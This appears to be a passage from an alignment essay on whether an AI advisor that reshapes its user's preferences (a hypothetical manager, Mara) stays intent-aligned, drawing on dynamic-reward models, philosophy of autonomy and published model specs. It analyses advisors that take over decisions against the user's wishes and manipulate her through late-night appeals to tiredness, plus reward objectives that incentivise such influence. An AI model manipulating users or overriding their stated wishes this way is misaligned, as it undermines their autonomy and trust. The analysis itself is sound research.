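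Trying to do what someone wants is a different aim from trying to make her want something that earns more, even if both lead to identical behaviour from February onwards. In Galbraith's chapter, a humanitarian keeps collecting money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The doctor may treat every patient well, and every patient sincerely wants treatment, but nobody would describe his driving as an attempt to do what they wanted.

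The comparison is unfair to the advisor in one respect, because a broken leg is plainly bad for the pedestrian, but a taste for delegation may not be bad for Mara. People also profit from changing others' tastes without doing anything wrong, as a wine merchant does by holding tastings. Steedman asks whether we can properly criticise sellers who give correct information only because it suits them, or whether everyone gains in such cases. Profiting from the change is therefore not enough to show that the advisor did something wrong.

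A stronger objection is that only the ratings affected the advisor's choice. It would have taken over whether its decisions were better or worse than Mara's. If takeover had been excellent for her department but she had come to rate it at only 5, the total would have been 2 + 11 × 5 = 57, and the advisor would have kept supporting her. This describes the advisor's reward, and a system trained on that reward may not have a matching motive. If the advisor did, it was not trying to do what Mara wanted in January, and its obedience since then was part of the same plan.

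Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes a similar charge under the name "preference laundering". A system might gradually shift what its users want in commercially or politically valuable directions, until its own objectives have become part of their preferences. It would then seem to be serving their wishes while advancing its own ends. The name recalls money laundering, which hides where money came from. Mara's instructions in July are genuine, and an auditor who checked whether she approved the advisor's decisions that month would find that she did.

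The accusation doesn't fully fit Mara's advisor, because its only objective is her ratings. It would better fit a vendor that charged per decision. The vendor would earn more from a user who delegated, whatever she thought of the results, and once she wanted to delegate, she would be asking for what the vendor's sales target required.

In a position paper that argues for models that adapt to each user, Gârbacea raises laundering as a risk but does not measure it. Gârbacea considers the risk manageable, partly because users could inspect, correct and delete the preferences a system had learned about them. That would do little for Mara, who in July might read in her profile that she prefers to delegate and confirm that this is right. Gârbacea's suggestion that systems could also learn what people want their preferences to be is more promising. For example, many people prefer not to be stuck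 in a filter bubble, and Mara might have said in January that she did not want to lose her taste for making decisions.

### Teachers, doctors and good mentors

The main objection to this line of argument is that it implies too many people act wrongly. If nobody may change a person in a way that her earlier self would have rejected, a teacher could not bring a bored pupil to like algebra, a doctor could not talk a contented smoker into wanting to quit, and a mentor could not show a manager like Mara the pleasure of leaving small decisions to her staff. An AI system that followed this rule could also do harm. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's initial preferences and serves only those, so it encourages the unhealthy patterns of thought he arrived with.

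It is also impossible to separate the good cases from the bad ones by the numbers alone. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. Over more than two steps, the system gets the highest total score by converting him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe other stories, and that in some of them the influence seems desirable. Mara's ratings would equally fit someone who had been happy on the sofa, hated her first month of running, and by the end of the year would not give it up.

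One reply is that pupils and patients often ask for the change. Steedman cites the philosopher Roger Crisp, who argued that people have, or ought to have, a strong desire not to be manipulated "without our knowledge, and for no good reason". Persuasion need not violate that desire, and people who go to a lecture, a play or a sermon may welcome it. Mara took on an advisor but never asked it to change how she felt about making decisions. This reply covers only some of the cases, though, because schoolchildren don't enrol themselves and the smoker may have gone to the doctor about a sore knee.

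Another reply is to accept the consequence. A teacher who makes a reluctant child practise scales is trying to do what is good for the child, or what the parents want, rather than what the child wants, and would readily admit it. The teacher is therefore not intent-aligned with the child, but this is no criticism, because intent alignment was never meant to cover every kind of good conduct. The drawback is that an intent-aligned advisor could not act as a strict teacher to an adult who had not asked for one, though many people would consider that an advantage. Parents and schools have some authority to override a child's wishes, but a manager's software has no such authority over her.

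The doctor and the mentor don't need to override anybody. The doctor argues with the smoker, who keeps smoking until he changes his mind. Carefully stated, the timing argument forbids only acting against what a person wants at the time. So Mara's earlier wishes limit what others may do to her in the meantime, but not what she may later come to want. The argument still rules out the January takeover, but it allows the mentor to persuade her to delegate.

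The gradual advisor, which leads Mara to delegate through ever-better drafts, is not ruled out either. The instrumental argument can distinguish it from the mentor in principle. A good mentor wants Mara to manage well and would stop recommending delegation if it went badly for her, while the advisor would stop only if her ratings fell. In practice the distinction is blurred, since a piano teacher may both love music and need to pay rent. Mara would also struggle to tell the mentor and the advisor apart, because they might give her the same advice in the same words. She could more easily find out whether they had told her what they were doing and whether she could have said no.

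## The view that it depends on how the wish was formed

On a third view, whether the advisor is intent-aligned depends on how Mara's new wish was formed, including whether the advisor told her what it was doing and whether she could have refused. An advisor can help create its user's wish to delegate, act on it, and still be intent-aligned, provided the wish was formed in an acceptable way. Otherwise, the wish is not part of "what H wants", however sincerely Mara now holds it.

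Nora Ammann stated a general version of this view in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023). Ammann argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. Developers therefore have to prevent AI systems from both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones. An advisor that tried to keep Mara exactly as she was in January could block legitimate changes.

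Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, and listens for weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste itself cannot be what is wrong in Elsa's case. Ammann proposes that the difference is self-determination, meaning how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps recommending videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the system served its owner's commercial interests. Ammann finds this case mixed and offers self-determination as a starting point, not a full account. Mara's case is most like Finley's, so it needs more specific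 tests.

### Two advisors with the same score

Suppose two versions of Mara each agree in January to a month's trial of takeover. Because both agreed, neither can complain that her advisor overrode her. Each dislikes the trial, but by the end of the month prefers to hand decisions over. All the ratings are the same as in the original example, so both advisors earn 101.

The comparing advisor changed Mara's mind with figures. It calculated what its own choices would have cost on her 40 largest purchases of the previous year and showed her all 40 results. It would have paid less on 26, and she had paid less on 14. The evening advisor relied on her tiredness. It brought up the budget only after nine at night, told her each time that she seemed worn out, and offered to take over one more task. By the end of the month, she associated making decisions with exhaustion.

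The comparison changes what Mara believes about the advisor's accuracy, which the original example held fixed. Few people would object if it did only that. The case assumed here is harder because seeing the figures also took away the pleasure she had found in deciding.

The two advisors would look the same in a record of the ratings. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like Mara's normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is best according to every set of evaluations the person could come to have.

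### Truth, relevance and weakness

One test is whether the advisor changed Mara's mind with information that was true and relevant to the choice. The comparison passes, largely because it includes the 14 purchases on which she did better. Showing her only the other 26 would have misled her, even though every figure would have been correct. The evening advisor may not have told her anything false either, since she really was tired. But being tired at nine at night is a reason to leave the budget until morning, and it has little bearing on who should draw up the budget for the rest of the year.

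It is harder to judge whether a reason is relevant than whether it is true. Mara's tiredness, for example, would be one of the best reasons to delegate if she had been exhausted for two years and her doctor had warned her about it. The main objection to the evening advisor is that it chose the hours when she was least able to argue.

A second test is whether the influence exploits a weakness. Exploitation is hard to define, because a friendly tone or a well-drawn chart also influences people. A practical check is whether the method would have worked just as well if delegating had been a bad idea. If Mara had paid less on 26 purchases and the advisor on 14, the comparison would have been a reason for her to keep making the decisions herself. The evening messages would have worked whatever the figures were. A good mentor's enthusiasm might fail this check too, so failing it is a reason for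 suspicion but doesn't prove manipulation.

### Openness about the influence

The advisor should also be open with Mara about trying to change her mind, and about how and why. The comparing advisor could tell her that it drew up the figures to persuade her to delegate and that its score depends on her satisfaction. She might check the arithmetic more carefully, but the figures would support delegating as strongly as before. If the evening advisor explained that it waited until nine because she gave in more easily then, its method would probably stop working.

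The philosopher John Christman used a similar idea in his theory of autonomy in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had, and if nothing had disabled her ability to reflect on it. In the evening advisor case, Mara never noticed the pattern in the messages, and she would probably have resisted if she had.

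Disclosure does not make every influence acceptable, though. Plenty of people buy things because of advertisements that they recognise as advertisements.

### A way back

Ammann's idea that a person should be able to correct the course of a change suggests also testing whether Mara can reverse her choice. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, helps explain why this matters. Elster said a person has an adaptive preference when, without noticing, she stops wanting what she cannot have. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less. If people are content only because they have adapted in this way, their contentment does little to justify the arrangement they live under.

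Elster also argued that a want cannot be mere resignation if the person is free to do otherwise. If Mara could have support back tomorrow and still asked for takeover, resignation would not explain her wish. Resignation might explain her wish if only the advisor now had access to the supplier accounts.

This test does not separate the two advisors, because neither stops Mara from making her own decisions again. It also covers only her choice, not her preference. In both versions she could return to support, but she would rate it at 4. A choice also does not always have to be reversible to be free. A sailor who signs on for a long voyage may have chosen freely even though he cannot leave in mid-ocean.

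### Endorsement on reflection

The last test is whether Mara would approve of her wish after thinking it over. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. An addict who craves a drug, for example, may wish he didn't or be glad that he does. Mara might want to delegate but wish she didn't, perhaps because she thinks a manager ought to make her own decisions.

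If the comparing advisor led Mara to her wish, she could go through the 40 purchases again and still approve of it. If the evening advisor did, she might also approve, until somebody showed her the times of the messages. So the test works only if she reflects on how the wish arose, as well as on whether she likes having it. Frankfurt did not require this. He held that the causes of a person's identification with her desires are irrelevant to whether she acts freely or is responsible for what she does.

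It is also unclear which version of the user should do the approving. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a paper on personalized AI advisors, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor meant to help people live better by their own standards could serve the user as she is now or help her become the person she hopes to be. If Mara hopes to become a more decisive manager, these two aims lead to different advice.

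### When deference becomes disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues use related ideas to define a harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, which goes on to look for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant, they call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that any of these is true:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are inauthentic to her values;
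- her actions, or actions taken on her behalf, are misaligned with her values.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could leave her with the right facts but pressure her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should come first. Or she could value the forest but, being short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, which could misstate her position.

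On this definition, handing over a decision is harmless if it does none of these things, although Sharma and colleagues warn that deference can create a potential for harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards. Losing a skill can also be harmless. They do not consider someone disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. It would be different if she needed the lost skill to see her situation accurately or act on her values.

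The comparing advisor leaves Mara with more accurate beliefs, and she delegates because she cares about what the department spends. The evening advisor seems to distort her value judgment. It kept raising the subject when she was exhausted, which led her to conclude that making decisions is not worth the effort.

Much depends on whether deciding for herself was one of Mara's values. Sharma and colleagues define values as guiding principles that hold across situations, not shallow preferences. If she merely liked making decisions, as she likes a window seat, neither advisor affected her values. But if she believed that a manager should personally make the choices that affect her staff, the evening advisor talked her out of a principle. Even the comparing advisor might have led her to act against one she still holds.

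Sharma and colleagues' definition concerns what happens to people, whereas Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring the options a person keeps. Sharma and colleagues hold that someone can act effectively in the world on values that are not her own. They also expect the harm to compound, because a person who acts on distorted beliefs or inauthentic values may end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. After a year of evening messages, Mara's staff, calendar and job description might all suit a manager who does not make decisions.

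The weakest part of the definition is the word "inauthentic". Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for a person's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. "Discover" suggests that the values already exist. If the people and tools around Mara partly create her values, the definition needs something like the tests above to distinguish pressure from ordinary influence.

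### What developers have written down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, gives this standard for reliance: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic treats the case differently if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in her interest.

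Other passages resemble the remaining tests. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It treats influence that Claude "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or that the person would be upset to learn about, as a warning sign of manipulation. It compares healthy dependence on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but says people's trust has to respond to whether the source deserves it.

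The evening advisor would fail several of these standards. But the warning sign relies on the system's own forecast of the person's reaction, and an advisor that had spent months making Mara comfortable with its methods might correctly predict that she would not be upset.

OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the value of agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

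Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once whether she wants to make an exception, and place the order if she says yes. If she is ordering cupcakes for her child's class, it should not ask. Under this rule, Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, would have the final say after one question.

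Clubic also reports OpenAI's view that models become paternalistic when they secretly decide what users really want, and that a model must not mistake its prediction for a decision the user has made. That view would count against the original January takeover if the advisor defended it by predicting that Mara would come to like it.

OpenAI has used a different kind of standard for emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, it defined this as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. That definition concerns the effects of reliance, not its origin. Neither version of Mara would meet it, since she only wants help running a department. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that standard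 would still require someone to decide whether Mara's year of delegation was beneficial.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. But he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Mara's case is difficult because by February she would confirm her request every time the advisor asked.

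These documents record how the companies want their models to behave, but they are not evidence of how the models do behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

### When the advisor shapes the reflection

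Suppose that in December Mara, who uses the evening advisor, considers whether she is glad to have delegated. She asks the advisor to summarize the year, and it chooses what to include. It has also told her for most of the year that deciding wears her out. She sincerely concludes that she is glad, but this is weak evidence that her wish to delegate was formed acceptably, because the same influence produced both the wish and her opinion of it.

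Further reflection may not help. Mara could ask whether she approves of the way she reflects, but the advisor may have influenced that too. Gary Watson made a related objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that wants about wants are still only wants, and that being higher-order does not make them more truly the person's own.

Mara could limit the advisor's influence by reflecting without it, with a colleague and a log of the messages. Better still, the advisor could have asked her in January which ways of changing her mind she would accept. She could have agreed to see figures and refused late-night appeals without knowing where either would lead. This is probably the most useful form of the test, since it relies on Mara's judgment before the advisor influenced her and doesn't bind her to her January tastes. Its drawback is that a proud manager might refuse to look at any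 comparison, although she would later have been grateful for one.

Another objection is that hardly anyone's wishes would pass these tests. Mara's January preference for making her own decisions might come from a domineering first boss, and she may never have examined it. If unexamined influence disqualifies her new wish, it should disqualify the old one too. A defender can answer that the tests apply to the advisor's conduct, and that the advisor is responsible for the wishes it creates but not for those Mara already had. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the tests can only determine which wishes the advisor may act on, not which wishes are really Mara's.

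Passing the tests also reveals little about the advisor's motives, which are what Christiano's definition concerns. Both advisors could have had the same training on the same ratings. The comparing advisor may have used figures only because they worked on this Mara, and it might have sent messages at nine at night if those had worked better. In that case, her wish was formed acceptably only by luck. A stricter version of the view would require the advisor to keep to acceptable methods even when others would earn it higher ratings. Both methods earn 101 here, so the example cannot show whether the comparing advisor would do so.

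### Out of practice

Even if the comparing advisor did everything properly in January, by December the Mara it advises may be unable to reverse her choice to delegate. The advisor would hand the decisions back if she asked, but she has not made a purchasing decision for a year, she no longer knows the suppliers, and her staff take their questions to the advisor. The participants in the experiment by Bauer and colleagues had a similar problem when they lost their decision aid.

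Elster's idea then applies even to a wish that passed every test when Mara formed it. If going back has become too hard, she may be content partly because she has stopped wanting what she can no longer do, and she might not notice this herself. Her endorsement in February therefore does not establish that her wish still passes the tests in December. Someone would need to repeat the tests during the year and check whether she is still able to make the decisions, as well as whether she is allowed to.

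Mara could stay in practice by making her own decisions for three of the eleven months after January. She would rate those months 4 instead of 9, lowering the year's total from 101 to 86, still above the 72 for support. An advisor that maximized her ratings would not suggest this. By December Mara might not want it either, since she finds those months tedious, but in January she would probably have insisted on it.

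## Which moment's preferences an advisor should serve

In January, Mara would tell her advisor to leave the decisions to her, but in December she would tell it to keep making them. She would mean it both times, and much of the dispute over whether the advisor is intent-aligned comes from disagreement about which instruction it should follow.

An advisor could serve the wishes Mara had at the start, those she has at each moment, those she ends up with, those she would have had without the advisor, or some mixture of these. Carroll and colleagues wrote eight such options as formulas in the dynamic-reward model and compared what an AI would do under each.

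### The dynamic-reward model

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

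The dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, alters this in two ways. It replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state that the person could be in, written θ (theta). Its transition rule also covers θ as well as the world, so an action can change the person who will judge the next action. Mara's example fits the model like this:

- The world has one state, since her department is the same every month.
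- θ has two possible values: her January preference for deciding herself, and her later preference for handing decisions over.
- The advisor has two actions, support and takeover.
- Takeover moves her from the January preference to the later one, and nothing moves her back.
- The January preference rates support at 6 and takeover at 2, and the later preference rates them at 4 and 9.

Mara rates each month by the preference she had at the start of that month, and the advisor's action determines the preference she takes into the next one. She therefore rates takeover only 2 in January, although it has changed her mind by the end of the month.

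The model can also score any month by any of Mara's preferences. A takeover in December scores 2 under her January preference but 9 under the preference she would have by then. Each step in the DR-MDP therefore has one score per preference, rather than the single score it would have in an ordinary MDP, and nothing in the model determines which to use.

Constant support is the best policy by the January preference (72 to 24), and constant takeover is best by the later one (108 to 48). Because no policy is optimal under every preference the person could reach, the problem has what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

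A change in preferences doesn't always produce this ambiguity. If a month of takeover had only softened Mara's dislike, so that she later rated takeover at 3 and support at 4, constant support would be best by both her earlier and later preferences.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a single reward function would not solve the problem by taking Mara's preference as an input. It would either score each month by the preference she holds at the time, which is already one of the contested answers, or leave the question open. They also prove that once somebody has chosen an answer, a DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP. A better algorithm would therefore not help with the choice.

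### Eight ways to score the year

In the table, *aₜ* is the advisor's action in month *t*, *θₜ* is Mara's preference at the start of that month, and *R(aₜ; θ)* is the action's rating under preference θ. Months run from 0 (January) to 11 (December), so *θ₀* is her preference at the start of the year and *θ₁₂* at the end. Σ sums over the twelve months. The original formulas use expected values, which Mara's example doesn't need because nothing in it happens by chance. The baseline, meaning how her preferences would have developed without the advisor's influence, is a year of constant support.

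| Objective | What the advisor maximizes | Constant support | Constant takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | 72 | 101 |
| Final reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ₁₂) | 72 | 108 |
| Initial reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | 72 | 24 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ), averaged over the preferences she would probably have in month t under the baseline | 72 | 24 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ), among policies that leave her preferences as they would be under the baseline | 72 | Ruled out |
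| Myopic reward | R(aₜ; θₜ), one month at a time | 6 in January | 2 in January |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ*), for one preference θ* that somebody has chosen | 72 or 48 | 24 or 108 |
| ParetoUD | No total; the policy must do at least as well as the baseline by every preference | Allowed | Ruled out |

The reason for using real-time reward is that whoever lives through a month should judge it. That seems reasonable, but real-time reward gives the advisor its influence incentive, and Carroll and colleagues expect this to happen often over long enough periods. Real-time reward also adds up ratings from different judges, and the later Mara may be a more generous rater. Takeover scores higher only if each 9 she gives is worth more than about 6.4 of January's points, because 2 + 11 × 6.4 is roughly 72. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's past and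 present selves are meaningful.

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against every preference the person could have. She initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts her in a state where she rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20, and she stays there only while the influence continues. In both states she would rather be left alone. Yet over 12 steps, leaving her alone earns a total reward of 60, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 225.

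A defender of real-time reward could answer that if Mara minded the takeover so much in January, she should have rated it lower. To give support the higher total over the year, she would have had to rate January's takeover below −27. But if she may choose her ratings to get the outcome she wants, so may the later Mara, who could raise her 9 until takeover had the higher total again. Each could keep adjusting her ratings to override the other's indefinitely, and the totals would no longer measure anything.

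Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. It counts only the preference Mara ends up with, so it drops her 2 for January and takeover scores 108. An advisor that maximizes it loses no reward for changing her mind against her will, because her earlier objection doesn't count. Takeover scores higher even if the whole period is a single month, by 9 to 6. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence.

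Myopic reward instead makes the advisor ignore the future, so it has no reason to invest in changing Mara's preference. Support earns more reward than takeover in January, and because support leaves her preference unchanged, it earns more every month. If her preference changed for some other reason, the advisor would take over as soon as she wanted it to. The drawbacks are that myopic reward still encourages influence that is rewarded immediately, and that an advisor that never plans ahead is less useful.

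Initial reward scores everything by the preference Mara started with. The hope is that if the advisor ignores changes in her preference, it will have no reason to cause them.

### What she would have wanted anyway

Preferences also change without AI, and initial reward ignores those changes too. Natural-shifts reward scores each month by the preference Mara would have had by then under the baseline. In the original example she would have kept her January preference, so the scores are the same as under initial reward, 72 against 24.

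Suppose, however, that by the start of July (month 6) she would have come to prefer handing over decisions with no help from the advisor, perhaps because a promotion had filled her days with other work. The first six months then use the January ratings and the last six the later ones:

- constant support earns 6 × 6 + 6 × 4 = 60;
- constant takeover earns 6 × 2 + 6 × 9 = 66;
- support for six months and then takeover earns 6 × 6 + 6 × 9 = 90.

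Under natural-shifts reward, the advisor therefore waits until July. This seems sensible, though it relies on a prediction of how Mara would have changed without the advisor, which nobody will observe. It is less sensible when the prediction is uncertain. If there is a chance *p* that she would have changed by a given month, support scores 6 − 2*p* for that month and takeover scores 2 + 7*p*, so the advisor takes over once *p* exceeds 4/9. It does so even if the actual Mara still wants to decide for herself, because her actual preferences are not part of the formula.

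Constrained real-time reward does use the ratings she actually gives, but it allows only policies under which her preferences develop as they would have without influence. In the promotion case, an advisor following this objective also waits until July and earns 90. If her change is uncertain, the advisor waits to see whether it happens. The constraint forbids improving her preferences as well as manipulating them, so the advisor that changed Mara's mind with 40 purchase comparisons would violate it, as would the one that messaged her at night. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed this objective, found that in most of their examples it allowed only the baseline.

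Any objective that refers to a baseline depends on someone choosing the right baseline. Constant support is a natural choice for Mara because it leaves her as she was. But suppose her company had installed the advisor with takeover switched on, and its engineers treated that as the baseline. Constrained real-time reward would then require a takeover in January, since only that would change her preference when the baseline does. ParetoUD would allow only constant takeover, because by her later preference every month of support would be a loss. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some content face the same problem. They often compare the algorithm with a chronological feed, but some have used random recommendations or no platform at all as the baseline.

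### One privileged preference, or all of them

Privileged reward evaluates the whole year by one preference that somebody has judged to be correct. Support scores higher if that is the January preference, and takeover scores higher if it is the later one.

The chosen preference could be one that Mara never has, such as Christiano's idealised version of what a person wants. Another example is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. An idealised Mara might share her January preferences or her December ones, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out which. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to identify a person's true preferences, if she has any. Developers could correct her ratings for bias, but this requires an accurate model of human error, and earlier research found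 that in general nobody can learn a person's biases from her behaviour alone. Developers could also put her in a situation where she would judge without bias, but Carroll and colleagues think this is even less realistic.

ParetoUD evaluates a policy by all the preferences the person could reach, rather than those of a single moment. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires every one of those preferences to rate the policy at least as highly as the baseline. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one preference and at least as good by the rest. For Mara, each month of takeover lowers a policy's score by 4 points under the January preference, so only constant support passes.

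ParetoUD sometimes allows influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who cannot choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to become either. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which was better, but both would rather have chosen than remained stuck, so ParetoUD allows the system to argue for either career.

ParetoUD would also permit more if Mara's advisor had a third option. Suppose it could draft decisions for her to edit, and she would rate a month of this at 7 by her January preference and 6 by her later one. A year of drafting would score 84 against 72 by the first and 72 against 48 by the second, so ParetoUD would allow it. But it would also allow ten months of drafting and two of takeover, which scores 74 by the January preference and 78 by the later one. Because ParetoUD compares only totals, the gains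 from drafting could offset the loss from a takeover that Mara would hate at the time, even one in January, when it would convert her.

In most cases, though, ParetoUD allows too little. Carroll and colleagues, who also proposed this objective, name its conservatism as the main drawback. They add that if a system can do nothing that is desirable under every preference, developers might consider whether to build it at all.

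### Why January is not a safe choice

Initial reward would have prevented the takeover, but it isn't always the cautious option. Carroll and colleagues warn that it can trap people in their old preferences, and can also push them away from those preferences and make them unhappy.

The trap called "reward lock-in" depends partly on when someone measures the starting preference. Suppose Mara's company replaces her advisor in March, after the takeover, and the new one learns from her ratings that month to favour takeover. Suppose also, contrary to the original example, that a summer holiday gives Mara back her taste for making decisions. The new advisor would still take over in September, because its reward reflects what she wanted in March. Regular retraining might not help, since a month of takeover would make her want to delegate again, and she would sincerely say so at the next measurement.

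An advisor that serves a person's old preferences may also try to prevent new ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps someone play a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. The player likes only delivering finished dishes, but considers carrying an onion across the kitchen, which would help the team. The robot blocks the way, because a player who carried one onion might start to like it and then deliver fewer dishes. Under real-time reward, the robot might instead block the plates until the player gave in and learned to like carrying onions. Each dish needs three onions, so the player would then have more to enjoy.

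*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models lock-in across a population and finds that the more strongly an AI anchored people to their historical preferences, the worse off the population was. The paper suggests that an AI could avoid some of this harm by quickly updating its picture of people's values. For Mara, quick updating could make things worse, because an advisor that updated monthly would treat her new wish as authoritative by February, a month after creating it.

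The other warning concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate every period of that life at −10. An assistant that maximizes initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it judges his life by his original preferences. The objective was meant to leave preferences alone, but here it gives the assistant a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show that the resulting unhappiness can be arbitrarily large.

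The example of Derek is adapted from a passage in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that doesn't involve an assistant. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He then lost it without coming to think less of poetry, and he asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

Parfit describes some desires as "conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if she still feels like it by then, and once the desire has gone, nobody needs to satisfy it. Many desires for things that people expect to enjoy are like this, but some desires are not. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed in life, while knowing that the wish will fade soon after they part. He wants her to succeed even after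 he has forgotten her.

Mara's rating of 6 for support doesn't show why she wants to make her own decisions. If she wants to because she enjoys it, the wish probably lapses when the enjoyment does, and there is little reason to hold her to it later. If she wants to be a manager who makes her own decisions, whether or not she still feels like it in December, then her January wish was also about December. *Initial reward* treats every wish as the second kind. *Constructive Alignment* makes the similar point that snapshots of preferences can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

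But even wishes that were meant to last can stop giving us a reason to fulfil them. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, firmly intending that it be saved even if he stopped caring, and then losing interest because of a new passion. If past desires count equally and long-held ones count for more, he might have to keep paying into the Venice fund for the rest of his life, although he no longer wants to and never will again, a conclusion few people would accept.

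Parfit treats desires that rest on values or ideals as a separate case. When someone gives up a desire because she now rejects the ideal behind it, he finds it plausible that she can ignore the old desire, unless she regards the change as a corruption. He also argues that she need not give equal weight to ideals that she expects to adopt later but now thinks worthless, because a rational person gives priority to the values she accepts at the time. If Mara believes in January that managers ought to make their own decisions, the advisor's ability to predict her change of heart gives her no reason to welcome it. By the same argument, in December Mara may act on what she believes then.

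An advisor could copy this by making a new plan each month and scoring the months ahead by Mara's preference at the time. Carroll and colleagues discuss this variant of initial reward and suggest that it roughly corresponds to what Parfit calls the present-aim theory. In January the advisor would score the year by her January preference and choose support. If her preference changed in July without the advisor's influence, the advisor would take over then. It would still push Derek into poetry, but would let him stop once he hated it. It would not rescue someone whose present preference resulted from manipulation.

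### Weighing one self against another

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while his values as a parent might have endorsed parenthood. He argues that someone in this position should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values and give weight to what each wants, rather than choose a single moment's preferences.

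For Mara, let *w* be the weight on her January preference and 1 − *w* the weight on her later one. A month of support is then worth 6*w* + 4(1 − *w*), and a month of takeover is worth 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*). Support is better if *w* is more than 5/9 (about 56%). With equal weights the advisor takes over, but only because her later preference favours takeover more strongly (9 to 4) than her January preference favours support (6 to 2).

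If each of Mara's preferences is weighted by how long she holds it, the advisor can again choose which preferences it is judged by through its choice of policy. After a January takeover, she holds her January preference for one month in twelve, so it gets a weight of about 8% and the weighting favours takeover. After a year of support, she holds that preference for all twelve months, so it gets a weight of 100% and the weighting favours support. Mara could avoid this by setting the weights in January, but then her January preferences would determine their own weight.

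Pettigrew writes about people making choices for themselves, and the case for letting someone weigh her own future selves doesn't automatically extend to software that would do it for her. Carroll and colleagues consider his framework an advance but doubt that anyone could easily set the weights for a long series of decisions. They also point to his later, stricter rule for nudges, that the person should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. The January takeover fails this rule. ParetoUD extends the same idea from one nudge to a whole policy.

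### The same numbers with another story

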